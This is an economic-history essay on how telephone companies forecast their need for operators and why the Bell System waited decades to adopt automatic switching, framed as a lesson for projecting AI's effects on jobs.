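# Telephone operators and automatic switching: how forecasts of labor demand failed, and what that means for projecting AI's effects on jobs

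## How operators connected calls, and how demand for them was projected

Telephone operators connected calls by hand at a switchboard. In the United States the job began with the first telephone exchanges in the late 1870s, and by 1920 it was one of the most common jobs for young women. Machines then replaced operators on local calls, one exchange at a time, until the Bell System converted its last manual exchange to dial in 1978. The Bell System consisted of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), its regional operating companies, and its manufacturer, Western Electric. It employed more people than any other American firm in the 1920s and served nearly four-fifths of the country's telephones by the early 1930s.

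The company had to project how many operators it would need. By one calculation, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities, but this never happened. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, compare the slow change to dial telephones with present expectations of sweeping automation by artificial intelligence. The forecasts are also comparable, because forecasters in both cases have to guess how much work there will be and how many people each unit of work will require.

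### A call across town

An exchange is the local office where subscribers' lines meet. In manual switching, an operator there joins two lines with a cord. The Bureau of Standards' *Telephone Service* (1921), a federal handbook, describes each motion. A call between two exchanges in a large city went roughly as follows.

When a caller lifts the receiver, a small lamp lights on the switchboard beside a numbered socket, or jack. An "A" operator, who answers subscribers, has about seventeen pairs of cords on the shelf in front of her. She pushes one plug of an idle pair into the caller's jack, which puts out the lamp, then throws a key to connect her own telephone set and takes the number. If the requested line has a jack within her reach, she taps its rim with the second plug. A click means the line is busy. If she hears none, she plugs in and rings.

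Designers could fit only about 10,500 jacks within reach of seated operators, so one switchboard could serve no more lines than that, and a big city needed many exchanges. To connect a call to another exchange, the "A" operator pressed a button to reach a "B" operator there and told her the number being called. The "B" operator replied with the number of an idle trunk, a line between the two exchanges. She tested the called line and plugged the trunk into its jack, while the "A" operator plugged the caller into the near end of the trunk. The "A" operator could see from the lamps on her shelf when the called person answered and when each party hung up. She then pulled her plugs, and a lamp signaled the "B" operator to pull hers.

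Operators also recorded calls for billing. Local calls by flat-rate subscribers needed no record. When a subscriber paid by the message, the "A" operator either pressed a key at the end of the call to advance a counter on that line or filled in a paper ticket. Every long-distance call needed a ticket showing when the connection began and how long it lasted. In large cities, one operator wrote the ticket and sent it by messenger or pneumatic tube to another, who made the connection. Large exchanges also employed "information" operators to look up numbers, "tandem" operators to link trunks through a central office, and "intercept" operators to handle wrong numbers and faulty lines.

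At peak times, "A" operators connected 200 to 300 calls an hour, or one every 12 to 18 seconds, and "B" operators connected 800 to 1,000, or about one every four seconds. These figures come from Erickson (1947), *Typical Women's Jobs in the Telephone Industry*, a Women's Bureau bulletin that Feigenbaum and Gross cite. "B" operators were faster because they did not speak with callers or watch for the end of conversations, and they took orders from the "A" operators only as fast as they could carry them out.

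### Who the operators were

The first operators were teenage boys, whom customers found rude. A Boston telephone company hired Emma Nutt as the first woman operator in 1878. According to a Richmond Fed history of the industry, other women followed because managers thought they were faster and more polite, patient and reliable than boys, and because companies could pay them less.

The 1920 census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry. Using the complete census records, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) find in *Answering the Call of Automation* that 90.5 percent of these operators were white, American-born women. Such women aged 16 to 25 made up more than two-thirds of the occupation, and only about one operator in eight was married.

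This was partly the companies' doing. They wanted women who lived with parents or close relatives and had good eyesight and hearing, legible handwriting, quick arithmetic, a pleasing voice, and patience with irritable customers. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online history of engineering, adds that they turned away women with "foreign" accents and, in the early 1900s, most women under five feet tall. The Bell System hired no Black operators until after 1940, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, who cite *Race on the Line* (Green 2001), a history by a former Bell employee. Any claim that the company was running out of women should therefore be judged against the number it was willing to hire, which was much smaller than the number of young women in the country.

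Operators also left quickly. Internal AT&T memos put turnover at up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, a company that wants to keep 100 operators must hire 40 new ones every year, or 400 over ten years. The Bureau of Standards reports that the average stay in large cities could be as short as one year, which would mean replacing nearly the whole force annually. Companies could sustain this turnover because training took about three weeks, but it meant that many more women worked as operators at some point than a census count suggests. Operators were about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women in 1920, yet Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940. A forecast of how many women a company must recruit is therefore much more alarming than a forecast of how many operators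 it will employ on a given day.

### Calls times labor per call

The number of operators a telephone company needs can always be split into two factors:

operators needed = calls × labor per call

The number of workers employed equals the number of calls multiplied by labor per call. This equation is true by definition, because labor per call is the number of workers divided by the number of calls they handle, but estimates of either factor can be wrong.

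Telephone engineers used a version of this every month. Their unit of work was the labor of handling one simple call, meaning a local, flat-rate call from an individual line that needed no second operator. They measured many operators and found that one of average skill, in a team of five or more, could handle 230 units an hour without harm to the service or to herself. Other kinds of call counted as more or less than one unit. The Bureau of Standards explains that to staff an exchange, a manager multiplied the expected calls of each type by the units per call, added up the results and divided by 230. For "B" operators the divisor was 245, and each call usually counted as a fraction of a unit. One typical business exchange handled about 13,600 calls between ten and eleven in the morning. If each call had counted as one unit, the exchange would have needed 59 "A" operators at the switchboard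 during that hour.

Forecasting calls was also routine. The average number of calls per telephone was fairly steady for a given type of customer and place, so companies could estimate future calls from the number of telephones they expected. Before they put up buildings or laid underground cable, they made these estimates for at least the next twenty years, and they revised them every few years.

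Labor per call was harder to estimate because several factors affected it at once. Network growth tended to raise it. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion possible pairs, and that manual switching became slower and more complicated as networks grew. The number of pairs somewhat overstates the difficulty, since operators connected only the calls people made. But in a larger city, more calls needed a second operator, sometimes a third, and each operator had more exchange names and routes to learn. Meanwhile, small improvements to manual switchboards saved labor. For instance, machines took over the ringing, and duplicate lamps let whichever operator was free answer a waiting call.

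### What an extrapolation assumes

An extrapolation extends a past trend or ratio unchanged into the future. A forecaster with two factors and a total can extend any of them, and the choice affects the forecast more than it might seem.

An invented town has 2,300 calls of one unit each in its busiest hour, so it needs 10 operators. Ten years later it has 4,600 calls in that hour, and the average call takes 1.5 units because many now pass through a second exchange, so it needs 30 operators. How many will it need after another ten years?

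| Forecaster's method | Calls in the busiest hour | Units per call | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the total again | not examined | not examined | 90 |
| Double calls again, hold labor per call | 9,200 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hold calls, raise labor per call by half again | 4,600 | 2.25 | 45 |
| Double calls again, while machines remove four-fifths of the labor per call | 9,200 | 0.3 | 12 |

All three forecasters may have excellent records of the past, but they make different assumptions about the future. The first looks only at the payroll. She has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that calls will double again and the work per call will again rise by half, or that some other pair of changes will multiply to three. (Had she added twenty operators instead of tripling the number, she would have forecast 50.) The second has thought about calls but assumes that the switchboard and the layout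 of the network will stay the same. The third assumes that everyone who wants a telephone already has one, but that the network will keep getting more complicated.

The fourth row has the same growth in calls as the second but only a fifth as many operators. This is in line with what AT&T's engineers expected in 1917, when they predicted that automatic switching would cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. A lasting change like this in the relationship that produced the old trend is called a structural break. After it, the old trend is a poor guide, however well it fitted before. A slump that cuts calls for two years and then passes is not a structural break, but the two can be hard to tell apart during the slump, even with the statistical tests economists have since developed.

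Stated more carefully, the second forecast is that the town will need 60 operators if switching stays manual. Because this forecast is conditional, the arrival of machines does not refute it. The forecast may even be the reason the company buys the machines.

Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did. In the equation it appears as a fall in labor per call, which need not reduce the number of operators. If machines halve the labor per call while calls triple, the company needs 50 percent more operators. New work means jobs or uses of labor that arise elsewhere after a task is automated. The equation omits new work because it counts only the telephone company's own operators, so even a perfect forecast of their number would not show whether young women will find jobs.

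### From the first switch to the last switchboard

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and a few independent telephone companies adopted it. The Bell System kept its operators for another thirty years and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service, in which the caller's dial drives the machinery that connects the call, reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

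In the cities of up to 100,000 people that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after the cutover, the switch to automatic equipment. Nationally, though, the telephone industry had more operators in 1930 (about 182,000) than in 1920, and in 1940 it had about 153,000. Women who were already operators at the cutover were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be out of work or in a lower-paying occupation ten years later. The young women who came after them found jobs at the same rate as before, many of them as secretaries or in restaurants. Operator numbers rose again after 1940, and the occupation came close to disappearing only decades later. The Bell System's last cutover took place on Santa Catalina Island, off California, on June 4, 1978.

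## The forecast that telephones would need most young women

### Fifteen years of growth

Forecasters in the 1910s had a steep record to extrapolate from. Every five years the Census of Electrical Industries, a federal survey, counted telephones, calls and telephone workers at Bell and independent companies. Feigenbaum and Gross tabulate the results, including these for the years before Bell installed its first dials:

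| | 1902 | 1907 | 1912 | 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones (millions) | 2.4 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Calls in the year (billions) | 5.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 21.8 |
| Calls per head of population | 64 | 131 | 144 | 212 |
| Employees | 78,752 | 144,169 | 183,361 | 262,629 |
| Employees per million calls | 15.5 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 12.0 |

(The 1912 figures for calls and employees are slightly too low, because they leave out the smallest companies.)

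From 1902 to 1917 the number of telephones grew almost fivefold, calls more than fourfold and employees more than threefold. Population growth accounts for little of this, since the average American went from 64 calls a year to 212. Telephone employment grew by an average of a little over 8 percent a year, fast enough to double in less than nine years. But it rose by 83 percent in the first five years, 27 percent in the next five and 43 percent in the last five. A forecaster would have expected employment to double in under six years by extending the first of these rates, or in more than fourteen by extending the second.

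Women held 171,000 of the 263,000 jobs in 1917, and the companies filled most of those from a narrow group. By 1920, more white, American-born women under 20 worked as telephone company operators than in any other job, according to the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of Feigenbaum and Gross's research, so it was reasonable to ask when the companies would run out of them.

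### A memo of May 1930

The forecast can be traced to W. M. Orbach, who made it in a memo to W. J. O'Connor, Assistant to the President, on May 23, 1930. The memo is still in AT&T's archives. Feigenbaum and Gross quote one sentence from it, in which Orbach wrote that if the present rate of growth continued, "in a few years we will need most of" the young women in American cities. The description of the group is Feigenbaum and Gross's bracketed paraphrase, which replaces Orbach's own term, so he may have meant every young woman in the cities or only those the company was willing to hire. The second group was much smaller because the company was so choosy.

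Feigenbaum and Gross also put the point more strongly than Orbach did. They write that the company would eventually have had to employ "essentially all" of these women to supply universal telephone service. Orbach had said it would need most of them after a few more years of growth at the then-current rate.

Orbach's forecast was conditional. The sentence begins with "if", and it also assumes that operators will go on connecting calls by hand. He can hardly have expected that, because about a third of Bell telephones already had dials. The sentence therefore reads as an argument for completing the conversion to dial telephones, since it describes what would happen if the company stopped.

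Government Executive's *Technophobia 1.0* (2010) recounts that the Senate passed a resolution against the Capitol's new dial telephones on May 22, the day before Orbach wrote the memo. Senators found the dial telephones harder to use than manual ones, and none objected to the resolution. The memo may have had nothing to do with the vote, but it would have helped the company answer these critics.

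Feigenbaum and Gross cite the memo when they explain why Bell began to automate, but a memo from 1930 is poor evidence of what managers feared in the 1910s. Other documents help somewhat. A 1917 engineering memo reported a shortage of qualified operators, and an internal history from 1937 lists the limited supply of operators as one of three pressures on the company in that earlier period, along with rising wages and the complexity of manual service.

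Feigenbaum and Gross concede that the company partly created the shortage by hiring so selectively, but they think a broader pool would not have prevented it. They would be right if growth had continued at the pace of 1902 to 1917, because doubling the number of eligible women would have delayed the shortage by less than nine years. Their data offer less support for the idea that a shortage drove automation. They found no sign that the adoption of dials was related to the share of local people who had jobs, their rough measure of how hard it was to hire.

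Orbach's "few years" is also hard to reconcile with the census. Telephone employment grew by 20 percent between 1922 and 1927, and at that rate it would have taken almost two decades to double. Perhaps he was counting recruits, who far outnumbered jobs because turnover was high.

### The story about every woman

In the popular version, someone at the telephone company worked out that every woman in America would have to become an operator. GilPress (2011) gives a milder version in a blog post on the history of the automatic switch, published in *This Day In Information*. The post says that callers disliked dialing for themselves, and that AT&T's "propaganda machine" won them over by predicting that the company would soon need more operators than there were suitable young girls. The post credits historians for several other details but gives no source for this one, and it presents the prediction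 as unconditional. Orbach's memo, as it stands, cannot be the source, because the memo was internal and the post describes a publicity campaign.

Congress's October 1955 hearings on automation would have been a natural place for the story to come up, but the testimony quoted in *Unemployment and fear of fiber*, a column in the trade magazine Lightwave, is about a shortage of jobs. Joseph Beirne, president of the main telephone workers' union, told the committee that automation would displace workers unless people used the telephone vastly more, and he doubted that the growth of the previous decade would continue. Clifton Phalen, president of Michigan Bell, expected new services to keep the company growing and thought workers would have ample time to retrain.

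Beirne also objected that people kept citing the telephone industry as proof that automation creates jobs. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, did so in a speech reported in Time's *AUTOMATION*. He called fears of automation "just plain silly" and pointed out that the number of operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950, even as dial telephones spread. Both sides used the operators as evidence about unemployment, and neither argument depended on a shortage of women. Still, the hearing record, the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), runs to 657 pages and may contain a passing remark about every woman in America.

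A similar claim is documented from ten years later. AT&T's *Evolution of the Switchboard* (1965), a talk to the company's directors, compared the current workforce with that of 1919, when Bell had 115,000 operators. If the company still had as many operators for every 10,000 telephones as in 1919, and still made every connection by hand, it would need about a million operators instead of the just over 175,000 it had. A million was about 1% of the nearly 100 million women and girls in the United States in 1965. The speaker immediately added that this scenario "couldn't happen", because customers would not have paid what such a service would cost.

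Two versions of the forecast have a source, Orbach's memo and the 1965 talk. Both are conditional, and neither concerns every woman in America. The publicity campaign that GilPress describes may have happened, but it needs a document to confirm it. The "every woman" version has no known author or date and is best treated as folklore. No named person seems to have predicted unconditionally that telephones would need most of the country's young women as operators. It would have been strange for a Bell official to believe this after 1919, when the company had begun to replace its operators with machines.

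### A billion possible connections

Behind the forecast was an argument about cost. In a network of N subscribers, each can call N − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible connections is

N(N − 1) / 2

A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers, and doubling its size roughly quadruples that number. Price's *Goodbye, Operator* (2019), the Richmond Fed's history of the industry, gives a deliberately simplified count in which eight customers need 64 connections and nine need 81. (Counting each pair once gives 28 and 36.) Price quotes the communications scholar Milton Mueller, who says that the cost per customer rose as the network expanded.

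It is less obvious why operators' work should grow with the number of pairs of telephones. Without a switchboard, the wiring would grow that way. AT&T showed its directors a diagram in which ten telephones joined directly to each other need 45 lines. With a switchboard, which was invented to avoid this quadratic growth, they need ten, and each new telephone adds only one.

Equipment costs inside the exchange did grow quadratically. Every operator had to be able to reach a jack for every line, so the company repeated the full set of jacks along the board. If the number of lines doubles, so do the calls, the operators and the length of the board. The board then holds twice as many sets of jacks, each twice as large, so the exchange has four times as many jacks to buy and maintain. This cost stops growing once the board is full and the company opens another exchange.

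Labor per call does begin to rise when a city adds a second exchange. With one exchange, a single operator completes every call. If a city's exchanges are all the same size and people are equally likely to call anyone in the city, half of calls need a second operator with two exchanges, 90 percent with ten, and 98 percent with fifty. Labor per call therefore climbs quickly at first, then levels off as the share of calls needing a second operator approaches 100 percent. Third operators and longer lists of exchange names added some work in the largest cities, but they give no reason to expect work per call to keep growing in proportion to the network.

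### What the census figures show

The national figures are evidence against the strong form of the argument. The number of telephones grew by a factor of 4.9 between 1902 and 1917. If they had all belonged to one network, the number of possible pairs would have grown by a factor of about 24. The number of employees grew by a factor of 3.3, more slowly than the number of calls. The industry had one employee for every 64,000 calls a year in 1902 and one for every 83,000 in 1917. At the 1902 ratio, the calls of 1917 would have required about 339,000 employees, 77,000 more than the companies had.

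Automatic switching can explain very little of this. Bell had no dial service yet, and according to Price, only about 300,000 subscribers had automatic service in 1910, all of them customers of independent companies.

However, these figures include everyone who worked for a telephone company, and the forecast concerned operators. Feigenbaum and Gross report that operators made up 54 percent of telephone workers in cities in 1910 and 65 percent in 1920. If the same shares applied to the whole industry in the nearest survey years, there were about 7.2 operators per million calls in 1912 and 8.3 in 1922, when Bell had only just begun to install dials. This is a rough estimate, but the survey's own count of women employees also rose, from 7.8 per million calls in 1917 to 8.4 in 1922. The work needed to connect each call therefore probably increased, while the companies economized on other staff.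 On the rough estimate, it increased by 15 percent in a decade when the number of telephones grew by 64 percent. That increase was large enough to worry a manager, but far smaller than quadratic growth would imply.

Defenders of the cost argument can reply that it was always about large cities, and that a national average hides what happened there. Much of the early growth in telephones came from independent companies, which had about half the market by 1907 and worked mainly in small towns and the countryside, where one operator could complete a local call alone. In an invented example, a city starts with 100 million calls a year and 16 workers per million calls. Later it has 200 million calls and needs 18 workers per million, but new exchanges in small towns handle another 200 million calls with only 8 per million. The overall average falls from 16 to 13, even though the city needs more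 workers per call than before.

Feigenbaum and Gross take this view in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022), an earlier version of their study of AT&T. They argue that the company automated to slow the rise in the cost of each additional subscriber in large markets, and that the benefit faded quickly in smaller ones. The order in which cities changed over fits this account. Cities that first got dial service between 1921 and 1925 had an average of 117,000 residents aged 16 and over in 1910, compared with 9,000 for those that first got it between 1936 and 1940. But if the machines had simply been expensive to install and cheap to run, large cities would also have come first, because they had more calls over which to spread the installation cost.

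A more direct check is to compare how many operators large and small places had before dial. In 1910, operators made up an average of 0.21 percent of adults both in the cities that converted between 1921 and 1925 and in the 2,660 smaller places that had not converted by 1940, which averaged about 4,000 adults. Among young, white, American-born women, the shares were 1.4 percent in the cities and 1.2 percent in the smaller places. If manual switching had required far more labor per call in large cities, their share should have been much higher, unless people there made fewer calls. The comparison therefore suggests that the extra labor was modest in most cities. However, it leaves out New York, where the extra labor per call should have been greatest, and a small town needed somebody at the switchboard even when hardly anyone was calling, which would raise its share.

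Even if labor per call had soared in the largest cities, the cost would probably have stopped the company from hiring until it ran out of women. State regulators could allow higher rates to cover the cost, but as Feigenbaum and Gross note, higher rates would have reduced demand and slowed the company's growth. The 1965 talk ruled out a million operators for the same reason. Orbach's sentence combined rapid growth with manual switching, but the cost of manual switching would have slowed that growth.

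## Why the Bell System waited thirty years to adopt automatic switching

Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but the Bell System did not install machines of that kind until 1919, even though manual switching grew more expensive as cities grew. Anyone who predicted in the 1890s that the machine would end the operator's job would have been wrong about employment for the next fifty years, despite judging the machine correctly.

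### Strowger's switch

Inventors patented automatic exchanges within a few years of the telephone itself. Myers (1952), in *Common Control Telephone Switching Systems*, mentions a "girlless" system from 1879, and by 1889 American inventors had filed 27 patents for automatic switchboards, according to *Only Connect* (2017), an online history of telephone switching. Strowger gets the credit because his design was the first to go into service on an industrial scale. Telephone lore has it that he wanted to get rid of an operator who was sending his customers to a rival undertaker. (*Only Connect* suggests that he may simply have been a worse undertaker than he thought.)

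His patent described a metal arm in the exchange that would do the operator's work of connecting calls. The arm could touch any of 100 contacts, each wired to one subscriber's line. In one version of the design, the contacts stood in ten levels of ten, and the arm could move up and around. To call number 57, the caller pressed one telegraph key five times and another seven times. Each press sent a pulse of current that moved the arm one step. The first five pulses raised the arm to the fifth level, and the next seven turned it to the seventh contact on that level. Pressing a third key completed the connection. The system needed five wires and two batteries per telephone, while Bell's newest telephones at the time needed two wires and no battery.

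Alexander Keith, the technical director of Strowger's company, oversaw two improvements that made the switch practical. The first was the dial. The caller turns it to a digit and lets go, and the dial interrupts the current as it springs back, once for a 1, twice for a 2, and so on. The second was to arrange switches in stages. If a caller in a 1,000-line exchange dials 357, three pulses raise the arm of the first switch to its third level, where every contact leads to a second switch serving the lines that begin with 3. The arm sweeps along the level until it reaches a free second switch. That switch then moves up five levels and across seven contacts, as before. With a fourth digit, an exchange can serve 10,000 lines. Engineers called this the step-by-step system because each digit moves a switch as the caller dials it.

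The first commercial automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, on November 3, 1892, with eighty subscribers. According to Price, Strowger offered his technology to Bell, which did not reply. By 1910 the country had 131 automatic exchanges, but even most independent companies still used operators.

### The panel system

Bell did not want to buy switches from a competitor's supplier. In 1903 AT&T acquired a patent from the Lorimer brothers of Brantford, Ontario, and in 1906 Western Electric assigned two teams to develop switches from it. One team produced the panel system, which Bell chose for large American cities. The other produced the smaller rotary system, which went mostly to Europe.

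In the panel system, the caller's dial sends pulses to a sender, a device made of relays, instead of moving the switches directly. The sender stores the digits and translates them into instructions for the machinery. A motor then drives a selector along a tall bank of contacts. As the selector moves, it sends pulses back to the sender, which counts them and stops the selector at the right place. Once the call is connected, the sender is free for another caller, so a small number of senders can serve a whole exchange.

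Because the sender translates the number, a call's route no longer has to follow the digits dialed. A call between two exchanges can pass through a central office that no digit represents, so the company does not need direct trunks between every pair of exchanges. A selector can also reach 500 lines, compared with 100 for Strowger's.

Edward Molina, a research engineer at AT&T, had shown that a large group of lines can carry more calls per line than a small group, for the same risk of a busy signal. A formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 gives an estimate of the effect. If at most one call in a hundred may find every line busy, ten lines can carry an average of about 4.5 calls at a time, and a hundred lines can carry about 84. Ten separate groups of ten would carry only about 45. In a step-by-step exchange, each level of a switch led to only ten contacts, which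 kept the groups small.

### The trials and the memo of 1917

AT&T had been testing automatic equipment since the early 1900s. A few dozen Bell exchanges bought a 100-line system, and in 1903 the company developed one for 10,000 lines. Feigenbaum and Gross cite W. G. Freeman's internal company history of 1937, which recorded that the smaller system showed the technology was not ready and that the larger one brought no material savings and no better service than operators did. In 1904 Bell engineers studied independent companies' Strowger exchanges in five cities, including Chicago and Dayton. That year AT&T's chief engineer described the future of automatic exchanges in the Bell companies as "more or less uncertain".

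Automatic switching had to compete with manual switching, which kept improving. In Chicago, the average time to connect a local call fell from 45 seconds in 1887 to 6.2 seconds in 1900, according to *Only Connect*. Small lamps replaced shutters that operators had to reset by hand, and a busy signal meant they no longer had to explain that a line was in use. Operators also began answering with "Number please" instead of "Hello", which had invited conversation. AT&T also doubted that callers could work a complicated system without a skilled operator's supervision.

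Bell continued testing almost without a break from 1907. In Newark, New Jersey, it tried a semi-mechanical system, in which callers still gave the number to an operator, who used the machine to make the connection. Feigenbaum and Gross date the Newark trial to 1913, while an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, dates the first installations there to 1915. Another trial followed in Wilmington, Delaware, in 1917.

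That year Bancroft Gherardi, an AT&T engineer, sent the chief engineer, J. J. Carty, a memo supporting the company's new recommendation that its operating companies adopt automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. Gherardi compared the machines with operators on speed, accuracy, cost and versatility. He also considered customers' opinions and the severity of the "labor problem," the shortage of qualified operators. By this time the machines could match operators on connection times and error rates, and internal estimates suggested that they would save money in large cities. AT&T's engineers expected the machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

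That estimate was about labor per call. If calls had kept growing at the pace of 1902 to 1917, a city that converted all its exchanges at once would again have needed as many operators as before within 12 to 17 years. The estimate also didn't show how soon exchanges would convert. The managers of each operating company decided when to replace a switchboard, so AT&T could only advise them. Many of these managers doubted that the machines were reliable or would save money.

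The Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company was the first Bell company to adopt automatic switching, in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Some histories instead give Omaha, in December 1921, as Bell's first automatic exchange. The likely explanation, from a reader's comment on *Only Connect*, is that Omaha had the first panel exchange, while Norfolk had step-by-step equipment. If so, Bell began with the type of switch that Strowger had offered it in the 1890s, despite having worked on its own system for more than a decade.

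### What depended on the operator

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that Bell was slow to automate because it could not replace operators without changing most of the rest of its business. They call switching an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with most of a firm's other activities.

Every subscriber needed a new telephone with a dial, a new number and a new directory, and had to learn to dial. The "A" operator had also kept track of calls and written the tickets for billing, so the company needed other ways to do both. It had to rewire exchanges or put up new buildings, hire people to maintain the machines, and keep temporary operators until the cutover. Because a large city converted one exchange at a time, calls had to pass between dial and manual exchanges in both directions without confusing the caller. Automatic switching also replaced wages with equipment costs, and the company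 needed regulators' approval before it could change its rates to match. Some customers refused to cooperate. When Wall Street got dial service, J. P. Morgan would not use it, and the company had to run a special manual line to his office.

The lettered dial shows how these things fit together. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a number, such as "Burbank 5553". A dial with only digits cannot transmit a name. The company could have given each exchange a numerical code, but its executives expected people to make too many mistakes with six or seven digits. In 1917 William Blauvelt, an AT&T employee, proposed printing letters beside the digits on the dial and putting the first letters of each exchange's name in bold in the directory. Callers would dial BUR-5553, which the machine would receive as 287-5553, and would have to remember only a familiar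 name and four digits.

This simple idea required changes to the telephone, the directory and the names of some exchanges. Three letters share each digit, so an exchange called Custer would have had the same code as Burbank, and one of them would have needed a new name. The idea also worked best with a sender, which could translate 287 into whatever route led to Burbank. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been feasible without the lettered dial. That may be too strong, since the idea needed no new science and Blauvelt came up with it in the same year AT&T began to recommend automatic switching. It may have come late because nobody at Bell had needed it earlier.

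Myers provides better evidence that these connections held Bell back. He writes that in the early 1900s many telephone engineers thought fully automatic switching was technically feasible, though uneconomical, only in places with a single exchange and individual, flat-rate lines. In such places, the machine would not have to connect calls to other exchanges, serve shared lines or handle billing for each local call. The engineers thought it could not do this work in a large city.

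The independents' experience is also consistent with the idea that Bell's existing equipment slowed it down. In La Porte, the Bell affiliate had left after losing a patent dispute, so the new company could design its telephones, numbers and directory for automatic switching from the start. Bell had millions of manual telephones to convert. But most of the many other independents that started from nothing chose operators, so the cost and quality of the early machines must have mattered too.

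Feigenbaum and Gross look for traces of this reorganization in census records. After a cutover, telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and fewer electricians, than would be expected from similar cities that had not converted. Most of the increases were small, since these were already minor occupations in the industry. The results confirm that automatic switching changed other jobs besides the operator's, but they do not show that the need for those changes caused the delay.

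### When automating one task does not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross also built a mathematical model of the company's choice. In a simplified version with invented figures, a telephone company carries out four activities for each call, such as billing it and maintaining the caller's telephone. Each activity involves one task of its own and also depends on switching, so machines could take over five tasks, including switching.

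Each activity costs 1 cent per call before any savings. The company saves 0.1 cent if machines do the activity's own work and another 0.1 cent if machines do the switching. It saves another 0.15 cent if both are manual or both are automatic. Machines for each task cost $20,000 a year.

| What the company automates | Cost of each activity, per call | Cost of all four, per call | Machines, per year |
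|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 cents | 3.4 cents | $0 |
| Switching only | 0.90 cents | 3.6 cents | $20,000 |
| Everything | 0.65 cents | 2.6 cents | $100,000 |

Automating only the switching makes each call more expensive. For every activity, the company saves 0.1 cent by using the machine but loses 0.15 cent because billing and the other activities are still designed around an operator. It would lose money even if the machine were free. In Feigenbaum and Gross's notation, a machine saves α/2 on each activity and a match is worth β, so automating switching alone never pays if β is greater than α/2.

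Automating everything saves 0.8 cents a call, but the company must then pay $100,000 a year for machines, so it breaks even at 12.5 million calls a year. A town with 5 million calls a year would lose $60,000 annually by converting, and a city with 50 million would gain $300,000.

The town's decision can change in two ways. It can grow until it has more than 12.5 million calls, or the machines can improve. If each machine saved 0.2 cents instead of 0.1, automating everything would save 1.6 cents a call, and the break-even point would fall to 6.25 million. Halving the price of the machines would have the same effect. In either case the company would go from changing nothing to changing everything at once, which is roughly what happened when a Bell exchange cut over. (In the full model, the company also sets its own price, so lower costs bring in more calls. The condition for automating switching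 alone stays the same.)

Nobody has measured α or β for the Bell System, so the model shows only that mismatches could have delayed automation. It also leaves out the compromise that Bell's engineers first found most promising, according to Myers, in which machines would distribute calls to "A" operators and replace the "B" operators. Callers would have noticed no difference, and the "A" operators could have kept writing tickets. But "B" operators worked so fast that calls between exchanges needed only about one of them for every three or four "A" operators. Replacing them would have eliminated at most about a quarter of the operators on those calls, far less than the 70 to 80 percent that engineers expected from full automation.

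### Wages, women and the size of the network

Some historians explain the timing more simply, by rising wages. *Only Connect* points out that American manufacturing wages more than doubled between 1914 and 1919 and pulled up wages elsewhere, until AT&T decided it could not afford to keep hiring operators. Price also thinks wartime wages were probably the most important factor. In 1921 the Bureau of Standards observed that economic conditions over the previous few years had greatly stimulated the development of automatic equipment.

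Higher wages fit the model because they increase what a machine saves on each call, but they cannot be the whole explanation. An AT&T engineer told a company conference in 1916 that Bell had to proceed with automatic switching, and the 1917 recommendation also came before much of the wage increase. Prices rose steeply in the same years, probably including the price of switching equipment, so the machines' advantage grew less than the wage figures suggest. Wages more likely affected when Bell placed its orders than whether it placed them.

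In *Component Innovation* (1994), which Feigenbaum and Gross quote, the historian Kenneth Lipartito emphasizes that Strowger's switch was only one part of a system. It needed several improvements before Bell could use it, and engineers still had to link automatic exchanges with manual ones and with long-distance lines, where operators made the connections. His account supports Feigenbaum and Gross's but puts more weight on engineering and less on billing or regulation.

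Lipartito's other article, *When Women Were Switches* (1994), is about the operators' work. Price quotes him as saying that women needed months of practice before they could do several of its tasks at once. Managers preferred women to boys for the job, and a 1902 Census Bureau report supported that preference. Operators took messages, gave wake-up calls and summoned doctors, and managers doubted that a machine could match such service. Milton Mueller told Price that with dial service, the customer did part of the work. The low wages companies paid women probably delayed automatic switching, because they reduced the savings from replacing an operator.

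Mueller also wrote a history of manual switchboards, *The Switchboard Problem* (1989). Price uses Mueller's point about rising costs in large networks to explain why automatic switching came first to small towns, since the electromechanical systems of the day also became more expensive per customer as they grew. Feigenbaum and Gross seem to claim the opposite, that automation was economical only in large markets, but both accounts can be right because they describe different machines. A step-by-step exchange needed more stages of switches as it grew, and each call occupied its own set. The panel system's shared senders and larger selectors made big exchanges more practical. The advantage over manual service also depended on the size of the town. A village needed an operator all night for a handful of calls, so even a mediocre machine could be worth having there, while a machine in Chicago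 had to compete with operators who connected calls in about six seconds.

### Monopoly, and the same delay abroad

AT&T may also have been slow to switch because it had little competition. From 1913 it was in effect a regulated monopoly. Regulators set its rates so that it earned a limited return on its capital, which could have weakened its incentive to cut costs.

The dates do not fit this explanation well. Bell faced its strongest competition between the expiration of its patents in the 1890s and about 1910, and some of its independent competitors advertised automatic service as more private and less prone to mistakes. Bell kept using operators throughout. It defeated the independents through its hold on the big cities and on long-distance lines, and turned to automatic switching only once the independents were no longer a threat.

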